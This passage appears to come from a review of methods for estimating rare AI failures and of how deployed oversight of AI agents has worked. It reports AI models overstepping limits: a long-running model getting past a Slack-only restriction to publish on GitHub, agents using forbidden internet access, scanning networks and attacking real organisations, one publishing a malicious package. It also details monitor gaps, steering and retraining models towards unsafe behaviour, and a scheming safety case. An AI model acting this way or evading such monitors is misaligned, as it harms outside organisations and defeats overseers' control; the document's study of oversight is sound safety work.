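Angell and colleagues used activation steering to build an unsafe version of each model. They averaged a model's activations over examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, took the difference between the averages, and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model generated text. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the model further from the original, which makes the weights less even. The researchers kept the two models close by mixing their probabilities, or by using the steered model for only the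 opening of an answer and the original for the rest. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For a harmful answer with a probability of around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. The method also worked for two everyday faults, inventing facts and flattering the user, and it saved the most samples where the fault was rarest.

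Rewording a request changed the risk far more than the researchers' choice of estimator did. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every request. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. The smaller figure is far too low to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples, but the comparison is still a strong reason not to treat the estimate for one wording as the risk of the whole topic.

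### Down to one in a billion

Steering needs examples of the behaviour in question, and for a very rare failure there may be none. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain a copy of the model to make the failure more common. The training has two opposing goals:

- It raises a stand-in score that responds before any failure has occurred. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the score might be the probability of issuing a delete command.
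- It penalises the copy for departing from the original model's probabilities at each word piece. The strength of the penalty adjusts automatically when the weights become too uneven.

Including some harmless behaviour in the stand-in score only wastes samples. But if the score leaves out a route to the failure, the copy may almost never take that route, and the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights can still look uniform in this case, because a route that never appears in the samples doesn't affect them.

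To check their estimates, the researchers used events whose true probability they could calculate, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most were appearances of a chosen word piece in a story of up to 50 pieces. The model gives that piece a probability of coming next at every step, so the researchers could calculate an accurate figure from ordinary stories even if the piece never appeared in them. They tested GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, both tiny by current standards.

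In tests with GPT-2, the method was used to estimate the probability of events that occur in between one in 100 million and one in 10 million 50-piece stories. It needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy takes another 38,400 stories per event, but even counting those, the method was more than 800 times as efficient.

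The efficiency gain shrank when the event was more complicated. For the rarest combination of three words in a fixed order, about one in 800,000, the method was 35 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. For three words in any order, it was at most 11 times as efficient. For a fairly common combination, about one in 400, ordinary sampling was roughly 60 times as efficient as the method, because the effort of training the copy was wasted.

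The accuracy is also modest. With 128 samples per estimate, the typical 95% margin for GPT-2's rarest events was a factor of about 15 in either direction. If the same margin applied to the example service, where the true rate is one harmful action a day, testers might report anything from two a month to 15 a day. That would still be useful to an operator who otherwise knew only that the rate was below 300 a day.

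### Estimates without an unsafe model

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event without building an unsafe model. They start many answers with the original model and pause at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the event. The model's activations can guide this grouping. They then make extra copies of the answers that seem more likely to end in it, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

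Suppose 100 unfinished answers each have a weight of 1%, and only two look suspicious. The researchers continue with 50 copies from each group. Each ordinary copy now has a weight of 1.96%, and each suspicious copy has a weight of 0.04%. If five of the suspicious copies end in harm and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate averages to the true probability however the answers are sorted, though bad sorting makes it less precise. Testers can also reuse the same answers if the operator later changes the definition of harm, whereas a model trained or steered towards answers that fit the old definition might rarely produce what the new one covers. The researchers report that the method was more efficient than ordinary sampling on several safety tasks, with small and large models.

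Another way to guide the search is to score whole texts and repeatedly alter them, favoring changes that raise the score. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues describe this method in *Rare event analysis of large language models* (2026), where they tested it on a model trained on children's stories, measuring properties such as readability. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to their own word events, it was accurate for moderately rare ones but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang's team had a competing method and chose the events, but it gave the scoring method a somewhat larger computing budget than its own.

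### Forecasts and estimates from a model's structure

An operator also needs to know how risk varies across the requests that users will send. If one request in 1,000 has more than a 10% risk of a harmful answer, a test with 100 requests has about a 10% chance of including one, while a day of use with 5,000 requests has more than a 99% chance. The riskiest request in a small test may therefore be much less risky than the riskiest one users send.

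In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to forecast rare failures. This branch of statistics studies how the largest values in a sample grow with its size, and extrapolates beyond the largest value observed. The forecast needs a risk estimate for each test request. Estimating these risks by sampling would have taken too much computation, so the researchers instead used the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer. That can understate the risk if the model would word the harmful answer differently.

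Angell and colleagues supplied the missing estimates by importance sampling. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrased requests and used 30% to predict the worst risks in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the paraphrases came from only 309 original requests, so nearly every question in the second group also appeared in the first with different wording. The test shows that the method can use a sample to predict the worst risks among more requests of the same kind. It doesn't show how well the method works on kinds of request that nobody tested, which an operator would also want to know.

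Other researchers have treated the input as random and the model's response to each input as fixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models that always choose the most likely next word piece, and estimated how often a random input would lead to a particular piece. One of their methods was importance sampling over inputs. The other fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the rare output. This second method came from work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Christiano, which has tried to estimate rare behaviour from a model's internal structure.

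Importance sampling gave the better estimates, though both methods beat ordinary sampling. The structural approach is still attractive because it would not require anyone to find a failure. Filan quotes an example from Ziegler's paper that shows why this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a standard scrambling function turns its input into a string beginning with 80 zeros. Testers would need about 10²⁴ tries on average to find such an input, but someone who understood how the model worked could write down the probability, 1 in 2⁸⁰, without finding one. Nobody can yet understand a large model that well, and the method Wu and Hilton tested falls far short of such understanding because it extrapolates from a statistical fit.

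### From short answers to long agent tasks

All of these estimates require a definition of the failure. Testers can estimate how often the agent deletes a live database, but not how often it fails in a way that nobody has described. A broader definition such as "seriously harmful" relies on the judge to decide which failures qualify. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could do harm that a judge wouldn't detect. If the judge never recognises a failure, the estimated probability of that failure will be zero, however good the sampling is.

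Careful human judges would solve part of this problem, but they are slow. With 1,000 samples for each request, as in Angell and colleagues' main test, the example service's 208 reviewers could cover ten requests a day. For one narrow failure in one situation, this is much faster than the 300 days of clean audits needed to show a harm rate below one in a million. But covering the thousands of situations an agent meets would take years, so these studies rely on automated judges or on events a computer can check.

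Long answers also create a mathematical problem. An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its word pieces, so small differences between the two models multiply. If the original model gives every piece a probability 10% higher than the unsafe version does, the weight is about 117 after 50 pieces and about 10⁴¹ after 1,000. Yang and colleagues kept their results stable up to 50 pieces, but an agent that edits code for an hour may write tens of thousands.

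Agents also act in environments that respond to them. Angell and colleagues tested single questions put to models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, and they sketch an extension to conversations in which a simulated user replies at each turn. For the example service, testers would have to simulate customers, files, error messages and other software, and the accuracy of the estimate would depend on the accuracy of the simulation. If real customers gave the agent confusing instructions ten times as often as simulated customers did, and most deletions followed such instructions, the true deletion rate could be close to ten times the estimate.

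Most of these methods require access to the model's weights or activations, so an operator that rents its model would have to ask the developer to run them. Even a rough estimate could help the operator decide which actions to review. For example, if staged tests put the risk of a wrongful deletion at one in 1,000 when a customer has two databases with similar names, and at one in 10 million otherwise, the overseer should check every deletion for those customers before it takes effect.

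## What deployed oversight has covered and missed

The operator of the example service knows what share of its actions the overseer reviews, but outsiders can rarely find this out for real AI systems. OpenAI has published more about its automated monitors than about how many cases people examine. In several breaches disclosed in 2026, random sampling was not the main problem.

### What OpenAI has monitored

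In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The system checks the agents' actions only after they have happened. According to IT Brief Australia, it had run for five months and covered tens of millions of agent sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest severity level. Safety and security staff reviewed the moderate-severity alerts, which means alerts led people to examine at most about one session in 20,000.

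OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. With only three, OpenAI could claim only that the monitor catches at least 37% of the failures employees notice, with 95% confidence. Employees can't report what they overlook, so the comparison leaves out failures that looked harmless to them and that the monitor didn't flag.

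OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, they had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. After about an hour of trying, the model got past its restrictions and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already adopted the technique, and six successive record-setting entries in a public competition cite it. The results were harmless, but reviewing the incident later could not have made them private again.

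OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that reads the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to look more closely. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low-severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model was permitted to end on a machine, which timed out before it ran. The timeout is reassuring, but it is poor evidence of low risk because the same command might run next time.

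The company had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It didn't report the number of sessions or the number of cases in the replay, so outsiders cannot put an upper bound on the failure rate or estimate the monitor's sensitivity.

A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning training, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored all the other training and use in which models had tools. The post does not say how much activity this left out. Choosing the riskiest work first is sensible, but with the rest unmonitored, OpenAI had little chance of learning from its monitors whether it had ranked the risks correctly.

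OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as one it calls Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it requires monitoring for all use that involves tools. In the new system, classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored, though this varies widely.

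The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Up to an hour may pass between detection and a pause, and the example service would take about 42,000 actions in that time. Both 30-minute limits are targets, and the post gives no measured response times.

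The rule requires the activity to stop when reviewers are unsure. This prevents a backlog of difficult cases from becoming a reason to let the activity continue, but also interrupts some harmless work.

### Breaches during security evaluations

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached the systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the incidents, relying mainly on the companies' own accounts and news reports. In each case, the barriers meant to keep the test away from outside systems were missing or failed, and oversight then determined how soon anyone noticed and intervened.

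| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed or disclosed it | Failure of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Noticed 19 July, after warning signs from May | Warnings misjudged, breach reviewed late |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Disclosed 30 July | Reviewed late |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | Disclosed 9 September | Left out of the first review |
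| Google's Gemini accesses three organisations | May | Press reports in September | Not clear from the public record |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve the site's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, nine days after the breach began, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

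By 26 May, 45 days before the breach, an internal OpenAI team had observed agents using internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, monitoring detected agents scanning the network, but nobody stopped the evaluation. After an outage, responders removed the compromised software and revoked the credentials involved. Cyber evaluations then resumed before anyone had connected the warnings.

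A higher audit rate would probably not have prevented this breach, because OpenAI already had evidence that agents were crossing boundaries and its staff misjudged it. More monitoring might have shortened the nine days, since the company later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all tool use. But an extra alert in June would have helped only if someone had stopped the evaluation because of it.

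OpenAI responded by changing both containment and oversight. It paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. It required stronger isolation, extended its monitoring and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also required staff to pause any activity they can't clear within 30 minutes, which is the change that most directly addresses what went wrong in June.

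The Anthropic incidents began with a misconfigured test environment run by another company. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the models had live internet access. Anthropic had removed the usual cyber safeguards for the tests. In some sessions, models attacked real systems as if those systems were part of the exercise. One model published a malicious package on a public site where programmers download software, so the harm could spread well beyond the intended target.

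Anthropic's review covered 141,006 recorded sessions. If each of the first three incidents took up one session, a random audit of 1% of the sessions would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one of them. Searching every session was clearly better than sampling, but the search came long after the earliest breach, so it could not prevent the damage.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it at first because its initial review omitted some sessions, and found it about eight months after it happened. This is the clearest case of harm going unreviewed, though the cause was a gap in a supposedly company-wide search, not random sampling. Raftari concludes that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its records are complete and that its search would recognise an incident. If some records are missing, reviewing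 all the available ones still leaves the audit rate below 100%.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It later described classifiers that can block a suspicious tool call, end the task and alert a person. It also introduced stronger isolation and checks of the test environment before work starts. These measures could stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic engaged METR, which evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

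In some cases, the model stopped on its own. One of Anthropic's internal research models did so when it recognised that its target was real. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, but only after gaining access. Raftari treats this account as provisional because Google has published no technical report on the incidents. The public record does not show whether anyone was monitoring those sessions at the time.

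Raftari's comparison cannot establish exactly what each company's monitors saw, because much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. But it does show that the failures cannot be explained simply by too few audits. In the OpenAI case, the main problem was a failure to act on warnings. Anthropic needed to check its test environments beforehand and examine its records sooner and more completely.

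### Human review in ordinary deployments

Frontier developers test unusually capable models in unusual conditions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture, drawing on a survey of people working on 86 agent systems in live or pilot use and interviews with 20 development teams. Of the 60 respondents who answered the relevant question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it takes fewer than five.

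Most of these systems work slowly enough to allow such checks. Two thirds of respondents could accept a response time of minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had systems that could work in the background. Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. Some let agents read a live system but not change it, and others tested an agent's changes in isolation first. About half of the surveyed systems served a company's own employees. Interviewed teams said they often started with employees because mistakes mattered less and people were available to catch them.

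At the example service, stopping after every ten actions would mean 100,000 stops a day. A ten-minute review at each stop would take about 2,083 shifts a day, as many as a 10% audit. The practice therefore suits small deployments, or checks much shorter than ten minutes.

Human evaluation was the most common way of judging whether an agent worked correctly, used by 74% of the 31 people who answered. With so few responses, the true share among similar teams could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. The figure also doesn't measure how many outputs people check. A team that checks every output and a team that checks one in a thousand could both report using human evaluation.

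A language model served as a judge in 52% of the systems. The interviewed teams that used one always combined it with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and the low-confidence ones went to experts. The teams also checked a random share of the high-confidence responses. This resembles the split between flagged and random reviews at the example service.

Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks and collected data between April and November 2025. They caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents that run for days, like OpenAI's long-running model, do much more work between human checks than most of the systems in the study.

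### How much review a reliability target requires

An operator can also start from the reliability it needs and work out how much review that takes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes running an agent on a set of representative cases and looking for the least costly oversight policy that meets the target, then testing that policy, unchanged, on cases that were not used to choose it.

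In one example of a clinical audit, an agent reads a patient's records, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and states its confidence. The oversight policy determines which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician. Without human help, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of 750 cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for only 29.6%.

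The two agents were almost equally accurate, so the difference in their review rates must depend on how easily the policy could separate each agent's good answers from its bad ones. At the example service, a 9.6-percentage-point difference would mean 96,000 more reviews a day and about 2,000 more shifts. An operator that compared only average accuracy could choose the agent that costs far more to supervise.

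Both review rates are high for such a small improvement. A perfect reviewer who checked a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases would correct 39.2% of its errors on average, which would raise reliability to about 83%. The rates may be high partly because the procedure requires statistical support for the 76% target, so the system has to exceed it by some margin. The result also depends on the assumed accuracy of the reviewers and on whether the selected cases contain the errors.

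Even at 76%, almost a quarter of the answers would be wrong. The target also doesn't distinguish minor errors from disastrous ones. Chatrath and colleagues allow operators to add a limit on severe losses, but a test of this size cannot verify a very strict limit. If 750 cases contained no serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures would still be 0.4%, or up to 4,000 a day at the example service.

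### What people find when they check

An overseer may review a case and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me*, a controlled study of 36 people supervising a coding agent, tested this with silent defects, which are faults that produce no obvious error. Participants were confident while missing these defects, according to a summary of the study in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

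*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) traced 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. Participants resolved the defect in 28 attempts (39%), and did better in the second round than in the first. Of the 28 successes, 26 came from checks designed for the particular task. In 23 attempts, participants relied on generic checks, such as running the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants did not always fix the defect, even when they had evidence that revealed it.

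If the example service's reviewers recognised only 39% of harmful actions, it would take about 7.6 million clean audits, instead of 3 million, to support a harm rate below one in a million. However, the study's participants were supervising their own tasks, and professional auditors with ten minutes per action might do considerably better. The study is stronger evidence that reviewers should devise a specific test for each case than that they recognise any particular share of harmful actions.

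Experienced developers also take shortcuts in oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily. Because agent-written code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, although a test can give that assurance only about the behaviour it covers. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

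The interviews also show that an audit rate leaves out much of what developers do to supervise an agent. Besides reviewing the result, they set limits before the agent starts, plan the work with it and watch it run. A developer who denies an agent access to the live database may prevent more harm than one who carefully reads the record afterwards. The study cannot show how common these practices are, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

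Early supervision is valuable because errors can occur long before they cause a visible failure. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the visible failure was another 67% of the run. In a run of 33 steps, that would put the error at about step 6 and the failure about 22 steps later. A person who checked the run after ten steps would be in time to intervene, but would have to notice the error before it had any obvious effect.

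Wang and colleagues examined failed runs of AI agents from research collections. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. A reviewer who looked for such contradictions could therefore catch some failures early. The percentages are only a rough guide to what a human reviewer would find, because an AI model annotated the runs and none came from live deployments.

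### The review of DeepMind's safety case

A developer may also rely on ordinary oversight in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm under default oversight, the ordinary controls within the company, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled humans. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The first claim depends on the premise that people subject to the same controls cannot cause severe harm. If the controls stop all but the most skilled people, they should also stop a less skilled model.

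In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found little evidence for this premise. DeepMind said it was supported by threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short argument that oversight of employees had worked in the past. They also found no adequate description of the oversight itself. It was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

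The reviewers gave two examples of a single change that passed ordinary controls and then caused severe damage. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. At that rate, the software would have sent almost 900,000 orders during a ten-minute review.

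Both events were accidents, so neither required skill at avoiding detection. They are strong evidence that ordinary controls can let a very costly change through. Whether they also count against DeepMind's premise depends on what "severe" means. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the $1 billion financial threshold that Barrett and colleagues set. DeepMind has elsewhere defined severe harm as harm consequential enough to affect humanity significantly, and neither event is likely to qualify.

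The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. AI systems can act faster and in greater numbers than people, and many copies may make the same mistake at once. They can also produce more work than people can review, and reviewers become tired or too trusting. A control that has worked for employees may therefore fail for a model, even if the model is no better than they are at hiding its actions.

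DeepMind had identified some of these objections itself and still expected its argument to hold in the near future. It clarified its main claim before the external review began and was able to comment on a draft. Barrett and colleagues describe their work as only a first response to the safety case. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research.
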